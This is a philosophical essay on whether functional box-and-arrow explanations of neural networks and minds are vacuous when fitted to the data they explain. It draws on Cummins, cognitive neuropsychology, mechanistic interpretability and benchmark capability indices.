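# Whether functional-box explanations of neural networks are vacuous when the boxes are fitted to the same data

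## What are functional boxes, and what are they fitted to?

A functional-box explanation divides something a neural network can do into simpler jobs and supposes that the network has a part for each job. For example, it might suppose that a spam filter has one part that detects urgent language and another that evaluates the sender's address. Diagrams show these parts as boxes and the information passed between them as arrows. A functional box is a posited part of a system, identified by its job regardless of what it is made of.

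Psychologists have long drawn the mind as a set of functional boxes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what goes on inside it, now do the same for neural networks. This becomes a problem when they choose the boxes to fit the same behaviour that the boxes should explain.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a calculation that turns numbers representing an input, such as an image or a sentence, into numbers representing an answer, such as "spam" or the next word of a text. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the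 neuron's activation. The numbers that any larger part of the network produces while processing an input are also called activations. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. One of its neurons has a weight of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, and another has the same weights reversed. When both inputs are 1, both neurons' totals are zero, so both activations are zero. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the first neuron's activation is 1, while the second neuron's total is −1, which the activation function turns into zero. The two activations therefore show whether the inputs match.

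Geiger and his co-authors set those weights by hand, but a working network gets its weights through training. The weights start out random. A program then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Programmers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but they do not write the method by which the trained network gets its answers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the components of a trained network take on specialised roles that its programmers usually did not anticipate.

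Today's language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Besides ordinary neurons, a transformer's layers contain attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give other positions, then adds in information from them in those proportions. This is how information from a name early in a sentence can reach a pronoun later on.

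Neurons and attention heads often don't have a single job, so the boxes can't simply be read off the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads and individual weights also frequently fail to correspond to meaningful roles. So whoever draws a box usually has to decide which part of the network it stands for, if it stands for any particular part.

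### Explaining by jobs and explaining by parts

The most relevant definition of functional explanation here comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975). To explain a system's capacity, one breaks it down into other capacities, belonging to the system or its components, whose organised exercise amounts to exercising the original capacity. "Organised" means that the arrangement could be written as a program or a flow chart. In a footnote, Cummins mentions the chart's boxes, each of which specifies the exercise of one of the smaller capacities.

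An assembly line is an everyday example. The line can produce a car because each station can do its own task, and doing those tasks in a certain order produces a car. A worker on the line may also be able to whistle, but the worker's function there is whatever they do that helps explain the line's output. Functions in this sense are relative to the capacity being explained. The heart functions as a pump when the question is how blood carries oxygen around the body. It also makes a noise, but that isn't considered its function because the usual explanations don't rely on the noise.

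Cummins saw that one can apply this method to anything, sometimes pointlessly. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these produce a characteristic "circulatory noise", with the heart's beating accounting for the throb. This explanation is presumably true but hardly worth giving. On Cummins's account, a functional explanation is more interesting the less sophisticated the smaller capacities are than the one they explain, and the more they differ from it in type, because more of the explanation then depends on how they are organised. Building the capacity to solve logic problems from the capacity to store ones and zeros takes a great deal of organisation, while combining small noises into a large one takes almost none. Cummins conceded that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between trivial and interesting explanations.

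A mechanistic explanation names the actual parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it, a minimal definition that many philosophers now share. For the assembly line, a mechanistic explanation would name a particular robot, the bay it is in and the welds it puts in a particular door. For a neural network, it often names a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour.

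Kästner and Crook distinguish decomposition, which breaks a phenomenon into sub-functions, from localisation, which assigns a sub-function to a part of the system. A functional explanation can stop after decomposition, but a mechanistic one also needs localisation. *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) accordingly treats functional analyses as mechanism sketches that omit some structural detail.

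### A task with an obvious box diagram

The running example is a small task with two pairs of items. The answer is True if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. If *w* and *x* are the first pair and *y* and *z* are the second, the answer is the truth value of (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). For example, the answer is True for AABB and ABCD, and False for ABCC. Researchers call this task hierarchical equality because it involves comparing two comparisons.

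The task comes from comparative psychology. Geiger and his co-authors trace it to work by David Premack in 1983 and report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while several other species, including pigeons, have not. It has since become a popular test case for neural networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a three-layer network for the task, in which each item is a random list of numbers. The test used items that were not in the training data, so the network could not have passed just by memorising particular items.

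*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes the task as computing equality three times, so a natural diagram of how a network might do it has three boxes. One checks whether the items in the first pair match, another checks the second pair, and the third checks whether those two answers are the same.

### Four things that "the data" can mean

Saying that someone fitted boxes to the data means little unless we know which data. If there are only four items, A to D, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible inputs. The correct answer is True for 160 of them and False for 96, and a researcher can run a network on all of them.

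The least detailed record of that run is an evaluation score, the share of inputs that the network got right. A network that ignored the second pair and output True whenever the first pair was mismatched would get 192 of the 256 inputs right, or 75 per cent. A network that ignored the first pair and output True whenever the second was mismatched would also get 75 per cent. The two networks would disagree on 96 inputs, more than a third of the total, but a researcher with only the scores would have the same data about both.

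Full outputs can distinguish networks that have the same score. They list every input with the network's answer and, for many networks, the probability it gave to each possible answer. Behavioural evaluation data are records of this kind, and a score summarises them. But networks with the same full outputs can still work differently. One network might get all 256 inputs right by comparing the items, and another because training had in effect stored 256 separate answers. Their outputs on these inputs would be identical. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations.

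Boxes can also be fitted to activations. If the network has sixteen neurons, a complete record of their activations for the 256 inputs holds 4,096 numbers. A researcher can look for patterns in these numbers, such as a combination of neurons whose activations are high whenever the first pair matches. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that such a pattern doesn't by itself show what the network computes. Their example is a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activations in one layer predict the refusals, an observer can decode refusal from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activations and the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes information that an observer can find in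 activations from information that the network uses.

The results of interventions are a different sort of data, because the researcher has to interfere with the network to get them. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and records the effect on the output. For example, the researcher could replace a single neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Sixteen neurons and 256 inputs allow more than a million such swaps, and changing two neurons at once allows many more, so researchers see only a sample. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does.

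These records are nested. The score can be calculated from the full outputs, and a complete record of activations includes the outputs, because the output is what the last layer produces. A set of intervention results normally includes the undisturbed run for comparison. This nesting affects what "the same data" means. If a researcher fits boxes to a score of 75 per cent, a colleague can still test them against the individual answers from the same run, because those answers could contradict the boxes. But checking boxes against the outputs tests nothing if they were fitted to a complete record of activations, which already included those outputs.

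### Vacuous, false and incomplete

An explanation is vacuous if its free choices could have been set to fit any data. This worry is familiar in psychology. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that a close fit between a theory and its data is poor evidence by itself, and that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any of them was ever likely. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* reduces this to the condition that a theory's fit is meaningful only if it was plausible that the theory would not fit. According to that paper, Kepler's work meets this condition because it was clear how the theory constrained the outcomes, so it was easy to see that data might have contradicted it.

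An extreme case of vacuity is a diagram for the matching task with 256 boxes, one per input, where each box produces whatever answer the network gave to that input. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables of True and False answers, and a diagram of this design can be made to fit any of them, so we learn nothing from its fit to the network's actual table.

A false explanation is better than a vacuous one because it contains a claim about the network that can be wrong. The three-box diagram is false of the network that ignores the second pair, and the outputs would show it. The diagram is also false of the network that stored 256 answers, though the outputs would not show that. The 256-box diagram contains no claim that could be wrong about either network. An incomplete explanation may be right but leave things out. If a network checks each pair and then compares the results, the three-box diagram is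 true of it but doesn't show which neurons do the checking. Further work can supply that detail, but such work can't improve a vacuous explanation, which has no definite claim to add detail to.

An explanation can be true and still be vacuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the claim that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". The powder does have the power to cause hallucinations, so the claim is true. But if the powder had put people to sleep instead, one could just as easily have said that it had a sleep-inducing virtue.

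Vacuity also depends on which data the boxes must fit. A diagram with enough adjustable boxes might fit any score but still fail to match the individual answers. The free choices include the diagram itself as well as its settings. The three-box diagram is rigid by itself, because it fits exactly one of the 2²⁵⁶ tables, the one with every answer correct. But a researcher who had seen a different table could have drawn different boxes.

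The boxology objection arises here. It holds that a researcher who observes a network's behaviour, and then draws boxes that would produce the same behaviour, has only described it a second time, since different behaviour would have led to different boxes. Is that true of the boxes people draw for neural networks, and does the answer depend on the kind of data the boxes were fitted to?

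## What does the boxology objection say, and how have defenders of functional explanation answered it?

The complaint is centuries older than neural networks. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleep, and they applaud him. Philosophers still cite this example when someone tries to explain a power by naming it.

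Such a power can have a proper explanation, though. Cummins borrows an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, who used the word "elevancy" for an object's tendency to rise in water of its own accord. Saying that a cork rises because it is elevant repeats Molière's joke. But the cork is also less dense than water, so by Archimedes' principle the water pushes it up with a force greater than its weight. We can find the cork's density by weighing and measuring it on dry land, whereas the doctors in the play can detect the dormitive virtue only by giving people opium and seeing whether they fall asleep.

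### Diagrams of the mind

Box diagrams entered psychology in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), describe how neurologists such as Wernicke and Lichtheim studied people whose spoken or written language had broken down after brain damage. From the pattern of losses, they inferred the parts a healthy language system must have, and some drew these parts as boxes joined by arrows. Others called them "the diagram-makers". They also tried to locate each box in the brain, but failed, which exposed the whole enterprise to "damning criticisms" from neurologists such as Henry Head in 1926. Psychologists were by then turning to behaviourism, which avoided talk of inner processes, and this kind of work almost vanished for the first half of the twentieth century.

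Caramazza and Coltheart regard the diagrams as simplified versions of ones that still have support today, and don't think the diagrams themselves were bad. On this view, a box diagram can still be sound even when researchers fail to find its boxes in the brain.

The field revived in the 1960s and 1970s as cognitive neuropsychology. Much of its evidence came from double dissociations, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, while another has lost B but kept A. Researchers infer that no single part is responsible for both. For example, they first attributed the grammatical problems in Broca's aphasia to damage in one system that handles grammar in both understanding and producing sentences. Then they found that patients could have either problem without the other, so they split the box in two. They soon split the production box as well, because some patients had trouble with small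 grammatical words but not with affixes such as "-ed", while others showed the reverse.

Caramazza and Coltheart see this as ordinary scientific progress, in which a single patient can refute a theory. In the same way, they argue, one five-sided snow crystal would refute a theory that snow crystals can have 3, 6 or 12 sides but never 4, 5 or 8.

A sceptic will notice that these refutations led to diagrams with more boxes. If brain damage can disable each box and each arrow independently, a diagram with *n* boxes and *m* arrows allows 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ patterns of impairment. Caramazza and Coltheart use this formula to explain why two patients are rarely alike, but it also roughly measures how much a diagram can accommodate. Ten boxes and ten arrows allow 1,048,576 patterns, and every further box doubles the number.

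Some dissociations may not need new boxes. Lambon Ralph (2004), in *Reconnecting Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked how the boxes and arrows work, and whether psychologists who knew the answer would still need a new division for every dissociation. One of his examples is a 1991 model by Martha Farah and James McClelland. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of tools, or the reverse, which suggests a separate box for each category. The model instead had one store of visual information and another of information about what things are for, and damage to one or the other produced the same kind of category-specific loss. Severe damage to the visual store also disrupted the undamaged one, and a traditional researcher would have concluded that both were damaged.

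Another of Lambon Ralph's examples concerns semantic dementia, in which patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients who have lost equal amounts of this knowledge can differ in how well they can name pictures. Researchers have traditionally inferred that those who do worse also have damage to a later step between meaning and speech. Lambon Ralph and his colleagues found that naming was worst in patients whose damage was mainly on the left side of the brain. When they built this left–right difference into a simple computer model, a single impairment accounted for the results.

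Both sides of this debate came to favour models that run as computer programs. Caramazza and Coltheart say that turning a theory into a working program always exposes unsuspected gaps. According to Lambon Ralph, however, critics complain that such models are flexible enough to fit any data, and also that they fail to fit some of it. He replies to the first complaint that anyone who has struggled to train a model knows how untrue it is. This is weak evidence, because a model that was hard to fit to the actual data might have fitted different data with similar effort.

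In 2009 Patterson and Plaut blamed "shallow, box-and-arrow theorizing", among other habits, for cognitive neuropsychology's limited influence. They also argued that the field had taught us little about how the brain does its cognitive work. Coltheart (2010), in *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science*, replied that this might well be true but was not important, since the field aimed to understand the mind's functional organisation. Patterson and Plaut accepted that description of the field but thought it unwise to ignore the brain now that scientists knew so much about it. Leaving out the brain doesn't settle the complaint about shallowness, because a psychologist who only cares about the mind still has to explain how each box does its job.

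The word "boxology" can be an insult or a neutral label. Beck and Clevenger (2017) use it as an insult in the title of *The folly of boxology*, their response to a claim that vision is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning roughly that what people think doesn't change what they see. They object that asking whether thinking affects vision seems to rest on a model of the mind as a series of discrete stages, which neural data don't support. If the brain has no boundary between seeing and thinking, it makes little sense to ask whether anything crosses it. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver use "boxology" neutrally, for an analysis of a system into parts identified by their functions.

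### The four charges

These critics are making different complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others. The dormitive virtue is an example of redescription, where the box only restates the behaviour:

1. The box credits the system with a power to do what we have already seen it do.
2. Crediting it with this power adds nothing to what we saw.
3. An explanation has to add something to what it explains.
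4. So the box doesn't explain the behaviour.

This charge clearly applies to the claim that a network solves the matching task because it contains a matching-task solver. It applies less clearly to the three-box diagram, since "checks whether the first pair matches" describes only part of what the network does.

The free fitting charge is that the boxes would have fitted anything:

1. The researcher chose boxes that would produce the observed behaviour.
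2. If the behaviour had been different, the researcher could have chosen other boxes that fitted it equally well.
3. A fit that would have occurred whatever the behaviour was is no evidence for the boxes.
4. So the fit is no evidence that the system contains these boxes.

The argument depends on the second premise. A researcher who looked at the behaviour first may still have had few diagrams to choose from, so whether the order matters is a separate question.

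The arbitrary boundaries charge is that other boxes would do as well:

1. At least two different sets of boxes would produce the observed behaviour.
2. The data don't favour either set.
3. To explain how the system works, we need a reason to prefer one set to the other.
4. So neither set explains how the system works.

In the matching task, for example, a rival diagram has one box that checks whether both pairs match, another that checks whether neither pair matches, and a third that outputs True if either check succeeds. Both diagrams get all 256 inputs right. But one box in the original depends only on the first pair, while every box in the rival depends on all four items. A network can't use both methods in the same place at the same time, and you can't tell from its answers alone which it uses.

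The no location charge is that nothing in the system answers to the box:

1. Boxes explain a system's behaviour only if they correspond to parts of the system.
2. No part of this system corresponds to these boxes.
3. So the boxes don't explain its behaviour.

The first premise is a philosophical claim about explanation, and the second is an empirical claim that can be tested by looking inside the system. Head could make this charge against the diagram-makers because they had looked and found nothing.

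Only the redescription and free-fitting objections claim that box diagrams are strictly vacuous. Both diagrams of the matching task rule out every wrong answer, so neither is vacuous once drawn, even though we can't choose between them. And if a diagram is supposed to show the network's parts but nothing in the network corresponds to its boxes, it is false rather than vacuous.

### What Cummins's test rules out

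Under Cummins's test, the smaller capacities should be simpler than the one they explain and different from it in type. This is a good answer to the redescription charge. The matching-task solver fails the test completely, because its "smaller" capacity is the one we wanted to explain. The dormitive virtue fails for the same reason.

The three-box diagram does moderately well. Comparing two items is simpler than the whole task but not very different in type, since all three boxes check whether two things are the same. The analysis becomes more interesting one level down, in the network whose weights Geiger and his co-authors set by hand, where neither neuron makes a comparison by itself but together they show whether two items match. The 256-box diagram, with one box per input, does badly because its organisation is just a list.

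But an analysis can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test measures only how much the analysis would explain if it were true. Cummins gives the example of the behaviourist John Watson, who explained a rat's ability to run a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each serving as the stimulus for the next. A conditioned response is much simpler than finding one's way through a maze, and different in kind. Even so, Cummins says, the analysis "proved to be of limited value".

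In *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983), Cummins added the requirement that we should be able to justify each smaller capacity independently of the analysis that uses it. For example, if we explain a child's ability to do division by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, we need separate evidence that the child can do those things. This requirement is aimed at free fitting, because a researcher who invents a convenient capacity will usually have no other evidence for it. Weiskopf quotes the requirement in defence of functional explanation in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011).

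It's harder to meet this requirement for a network that produces only one kind of answer. Suppose we try to test the first box by itself by holding the second pair at AA and varying the first, so that the correct answer is True exactly when the first pair matches. These sixteen inputs are among the 256 that the researcher used to draw the boxes, so the network that had stored all 256 answers would pass too.

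Psychologists can sometimes get independent evidence about a person's method from how long they take. Someone could multiply 24 by 89 by adding up 89 copies of 24, or by adding 24 × 9 and 24 × 80. Both methods give 2,136. But changing the problem to 24 × 12 removes 77 copies from the first method and leaves the second almost as long, so a much faster answer would suggest that the person uses the first.

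Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses a well-known experiment of this type. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a pause, another number, and asked whether it had been on the list. If people went through the list in memory and stopped when they found the number, a list of six would take 3.5 comparisons on average when the number was there and six when it wasn't, so they should have been quicker to answer "yes" than "no". But the times were equal, and Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they answer.

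Behavioural data can count against a box diagram, since Sternberg's response times ruled out the one in which people stop at a match. But the times fit more than one of the remaining diagrams. For example, people who compared the new number with the whole list at once, then waited for the slowest comparison to finish, would also take equally long in both cases. Timing helps even less with the matching network, because the network runs through the same layers whatever the input.

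### Boxes as unfinished mechanisms

Piccinini and Craver think that psychologists will often be in this position if they only use behavioural evidence. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* (2020), a critical discussion of their *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, lays out their argument. Two theories can posit different inner workings and still predict all the same behaviour. Without evidence of which one describes the system's actual components, neither has the support it needs to explain anything. A psychologist who accepts any diagram that fits the behaviour therefore can't distinguish an explanation from a mere means of prediction.

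Piccinini and Craver regard a functional analysis as a mechanism sketch, with gaps for later research to fill, and they don't conclude that psychologists should abandon their boxes. For example, a box diagram of how people recognise faces might include a store of faces they have seen before. Neuroscientists could fill in that box by showing that a certain region of the brain stores those faces. In an early announcement of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they leave some of the mechanism unstated.

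Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in this position: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analyses are mechanistic, and that they are unsatisfactory as they stand. Only the third counts against someone with a box diagram, and it is milder than the boxology objection. A person who offers a diagram as a sketch is claiming that the system has parts that do these jobs. That claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't vacuous. But if the parts don't turn up, the person can't defend the diagram by saying that the boxes were only ever functional.

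David Kaplan and Carl Craver made the demand for parts more precise in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). In their view, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. A model can leave out a great deal and still meet it, as long as what remains corresponds to real features of the mechanism.

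A model can predict very well without meeting this requirement. Weiskopf cites Craver's example of the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, which relates the voltage across a neuron's membrane to how easily charged particles pass through it. Craver regards the equation as a description of the phenomenon, because it doesn't identify what in the membrane produces this relationship. Similarly, the formula (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*) predicts every answer of a network that has mastered the matching task, but doesn't identify what in the network produces those answers. To satisfy Kaplan and Craver, a researcher would have to find something in the network that varies with whether the first pair matches, and show that it has the right effect on the output. There must also be some limit on what counts as a correspondence, because researchers have proved that, under fairly general assumptions, sufficiently flexible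 correspondences can match almost any network to almost any diagram.

*The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver infer what is the case from what ought to be. They conclude that the analyses psychologists actually give are mechanism sketches, but they argue for this by claiming that analyses which aren't sketches fail to explain, which only shows that psychologists *should* give sketches. According to the paper, whether a box diagram is a sketch depends on whether its author intends the boxes to refer to neural structures. The paper also cites Catherine Stinson, who found several cases in research on attention and memory where psychologists had not replaced their functional terms with neural ones over time.

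This is a fair criticism of the argument, but it does little to defend box diagrams. The boxology objection is about whether they explain anything, which depends on what a good explanation requires. If Piccinini and Craver are wrong about what psychologists intend but right about what they should be doing, the objection applies even more strongly to a diagram that makes no claim about parts. The point about intentions is still useful for neural networks. Two researchers could publish the same three-box diagram, one meaning that the network has three such parts and the other only that it behaves as if it did. The same discovery inside the network could refute the first claim without affecting the second.

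### Explaining without matching parts

Weiskopf rejects the demand that the boxes in a functional analysis match parts of the system. The argument for this demand is that an analysis without components can only redescribe the phenomenon or show how it might come about, and that neither is an explanation. Weiskopf replies that the difference between a possible account and the actual one is a matter of evidence. A functional analysis starts as a guess, like any other hypothesis, and becomes more credible as evidence counts against its rivals.

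One of his examples is JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognise objects. It passes a line drawing through seven layers. The early layers detect edges, corners and axes of symmetry. Later layers use these to identify simple solid shapes, such as blocks and cones, and how they fit together. The last layer identifies the object.

Weiskopf doubts that the brain has a separate area for each of JIM's layers, though the layers look like a list of parts. He says what matters is that some stable pattern of organisation in the brain performs each layer's function, even if that pattern is spread over many areas. JIM also includes some outright fictions. Its cells fire in step because special links connect them at effectively infinite speed, which Hummel and Biederman knew was impossible. Areas of the brain do synchronise their activity, and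 the links stand in for whatever makes that happen.

Weiskopf considers the objection that models like JIM, a model of object recognition, are "entirely unconstrained" because some strange mapping could make any model true of the brain. He answers that evidence can count for or against these models without any neuroscience. People recognise an object about as well when its image is larger, shifted or mirror-reversed, but do worse when the image is rotated, and JIM shows the same pattern. If JIM had coped equally well with rotation, that would have counted against it. He also mentions that SUSTAIN, a model of how people learn categories, has succeeded on many different tasks with a single set of parameter values. This is a strong reply to the charge of free fitting, because the modellers did not adjust the values to each new result.

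The reply is less effective against the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary. ALCOVE, another model that Weiskopf discusses, classifies a new object by comparing it with remembered individual examples, while SUSTAIN can also use averages of them. So the two models put different things in the "memory" box. Weiskopf points out that psychologists argue about which is right using behavioural evidence, which constrains both models. But he calls the debate live, so as of 2011 the evidence had not settled what belonged in the box.

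He also argues that cognitive models, unlike mere descriptions, let us work out what would happen if the system were different. Researchers can run ALCOVE under new conditions or damage it artificially and see how its performance changes. But damaging the program only shows what the program would do. It tells us about the brain if the model has captured the brain's causal structure, which is what's in dispute. To answer the critic, researchers also have to disrupt the real system and check that it changes in the same way.

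Weiskopf's better argument uses Craver's own standards for what counts as a real part. Craver requires that a part have a stable cluster of properties, be detectable in several independent ways, be open to manipulation, and exist under normal conditions. Weiskopf thinks that attention, as ALCOVE represents it, meets all four standards. Its effects can be detected in how people sort objects, which objects they judge similar, and which features they overlook. Experimenters can alter it with rewards or distractions. Yet there may be no particular place in the brain where it acts on categorisation. If Weiskopf is right, a box can meet Craver's standards without having a location, and the first premise of the no-location charge is too strong.

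This leaves it unclear how much freedom a psychologist has. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) stresses that psychological and neuroscientific models come from different theoretical frameworks, concern different experimental phenomena and are tested differently, so they shouldn't be expected to fit together neatly. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* leaves open how much the two kinds of model can differ in their accounts of causal structure, and what to do when they disagree.

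Rumana suggests that the answer depends on what we want to explain. For a general type of behaviour, we can often leave out the parts, since different parts might do the same job in different individuals. But if we want a full account of one individual's behaviour on one occasion, anything that made a difference to it is relevant, including the parts. Rumana makes a further exception for "why this rather than that?" questions. Sternberg's finding answers one such question, about why people took as long as they did rather than longer when the number wasn't on the list. Checking the whole list explains that, wherever in the brain the checking happens.

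This distinction matters for neural networks because interpretability researchers often study a single trained network. They can explain why it answered False rather than True to ABCC by saying that it compares each pair and found only one match. They need evidence that the network makes these comparisons, but they don't need to list its neurons unless they want to give a full account of how this particular network arrived at False.

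In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), the philosopher Lauren Ross gives an example of an explanation that works by leaving out the parts. Some neurons with quite different molecular make-ups all start firing very slowly when their input current passes a threshold, and gradually speed up as it increases. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of many such neurons reduce to the same simple model near the threshold. Ross argues that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike, because it shows that the differences between them don't matter. She draws on the philosopher Robert Batterman's idea of a minimal model, which explains a pattern that many systems share by leaving out the details that distinguish them. In her view, this kind of explanation doesn't fit Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

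Ross's example is good evidence that an explanation can work without describing each system's parts, but it gives much less support to a box diagram fitted to behaviour. The mathematicians derived their simple model from the detailed ones, so they could prove which details were irrelevant. To defend the three-box diagram in the same way, a researcher would need to show that the details it leaves out don't matter, for example by showing that networks trained from different random starting weights all learn to compare the pairs separately, even though their final weights differ.

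### The dispute reaches neural networks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins brought this debate to neural networks in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 1* (2024). They treat an artificial network as a model and ask whether it can explain how an animal's brain works. They defend 3M++, their version of Kaplan and Craver's requirement. First, the model must be abstract but detailed enough to be "runnable", so that it produces behaviour when given an input. Second, the modeller must state how the model maps onto the brain, using the same principles scientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's.

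Requiring a runnable model helps with the shallowness that Patterson and Plaut complained about. The three-box diagram is runnable because anyone can work through the boxes from an input such as ABCC to the output False. A diagram in which one box "understands the context" isn't runnable, because it contains no instructions for that box. However, the diagram with 256 boxes is also runnable, so this requirement doesn't exclude free fitting.

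The mapping requirement does more to prevent free fitting. Two animals of the same species don't have neurons that correspond one to one, so scientists already need some flexibility to compare their brains. Cao and Yamins allow about the same flexibility when comparing a model to a brain, which stops a modeller from choosing whatever mapping makes the model succeed. Someone with a box diagram of a network could adopt a similar rule by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much flexibility it takes to map one onto another. If the boxes need a far more flexible mapping than that, the success the researcher credits to the boxes may come from the mapping.

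In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence, 2024), Marcin Rabiza takes the network itself as the thing to explain and treats its neurons, layers and circuits as candidate parts of a mechanism. After decomposition and localisation, researchers put the account back together to see how the parts jointly produce the behaviour. Rabiza calls some existing analyses of networks mechanism sketches, meaning that they have begun this work but left gaps.

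It's more reasonable to ask for the missing parts in a network than in a brain, because a researcher with full access to a network can record every activation and change any of them. The diagram-makers had no way to watch a living brain at work, and psychologists can still record only a small fraction of its activity. Weiskopf's warning still applies to networks, because the comparison of the first pair might be spread over all sixteen neurons rather than done by any single one. But a researcher with full access, unlike someone who has only the network's test scores, can search for a pattern across the sixteen and then test whether changing it changes the answer.

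## Can boxes inferred from test scores alone say more than the scores?

Functional boxes are hardest to defend when a researcher has only a network's test results. This is common because companies often publish a model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) without letting outsiders see its activations. Researchers studying these scores often credit models with "abilities" such as reasoning or comprehension. Such an ability is a functional box. Its function is to produce good scores on certain tests, but nobody has said where in the network it is.

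### Counting the free choices

Suppose ten models take the same twenty tests, which gives 200 scores. We could explain the scores by giving each model a separate ability for each test. A model would then score 70 on the third test because its third-test ability is 70. This explanation has 200 free numbers for 200 scores, so it would fit any table of scores and is as empty as the diagram with one box per input.

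Now suppose that each model has a single ability, and that

score = ability of model × weight of test + baseline of test.

The weight is how much the ability helps on that test, and the baseline is what a model with an ability of zero would score. Ten abilities, twenty weights and twenty baselines make 50 numbers, but two of them only set the scale and zero point of the abilities. Doubling every ability and halving every weight leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 1 to every ability and subtracting each test's weight from its baseline. That leaves 48 free numbers to fit 200 scores.

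Most tables of scores won't fit the explanation. If one model beats another by 5 points on the first test and by 10 on the second, the second test must have twice the weight of the first, so the gap between any other two models must also double. If another pair had a gap of 5 points on the first test and the model that lost that test won the second, the explanation would be wrong, unless noise in the scores could account for the reversal.

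A researcher could rescue the explanation by adding a second ability with its own weight on each test. With *k* abilities, the explanation has 10*k* + 20*k* + 20 numbers, of which *k*² + *k* only set the scales. That leaves 74 free numbers with two abilities and 98 with three. With nine, it leaves exactly 200, and the explanation again fits every possible table.

Fitting boxes to the data they explain doesn't always make the explanation vacuous. The objection that the boxes could fit any scores holds for nine abilities, but a single ability would have fitted most other possible tables of scores badly, whatever numbers the researcher chose. But the researcher also chooses the number of abilities. Someone who stops at two, but would have gone up to nine if necessary, would have found a fit whatever the scores were.

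### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Inside the curve, this is the one-ability formula from the ten-model example, with α as the weight and −α*D* as the baseline. It has the same two spare numbers, which Ho and colleagues remove by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a steepness of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

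The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the full table, because most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks. By the same count as before, the formula has 179 + 38 + 38 − 2 = 253 free numbers, or about one for every five scores. Fitting set these numbers to keep the squared errors small, with a mild penalty for extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted on average for 71 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ, though it could easily have fitted the scores poorly.

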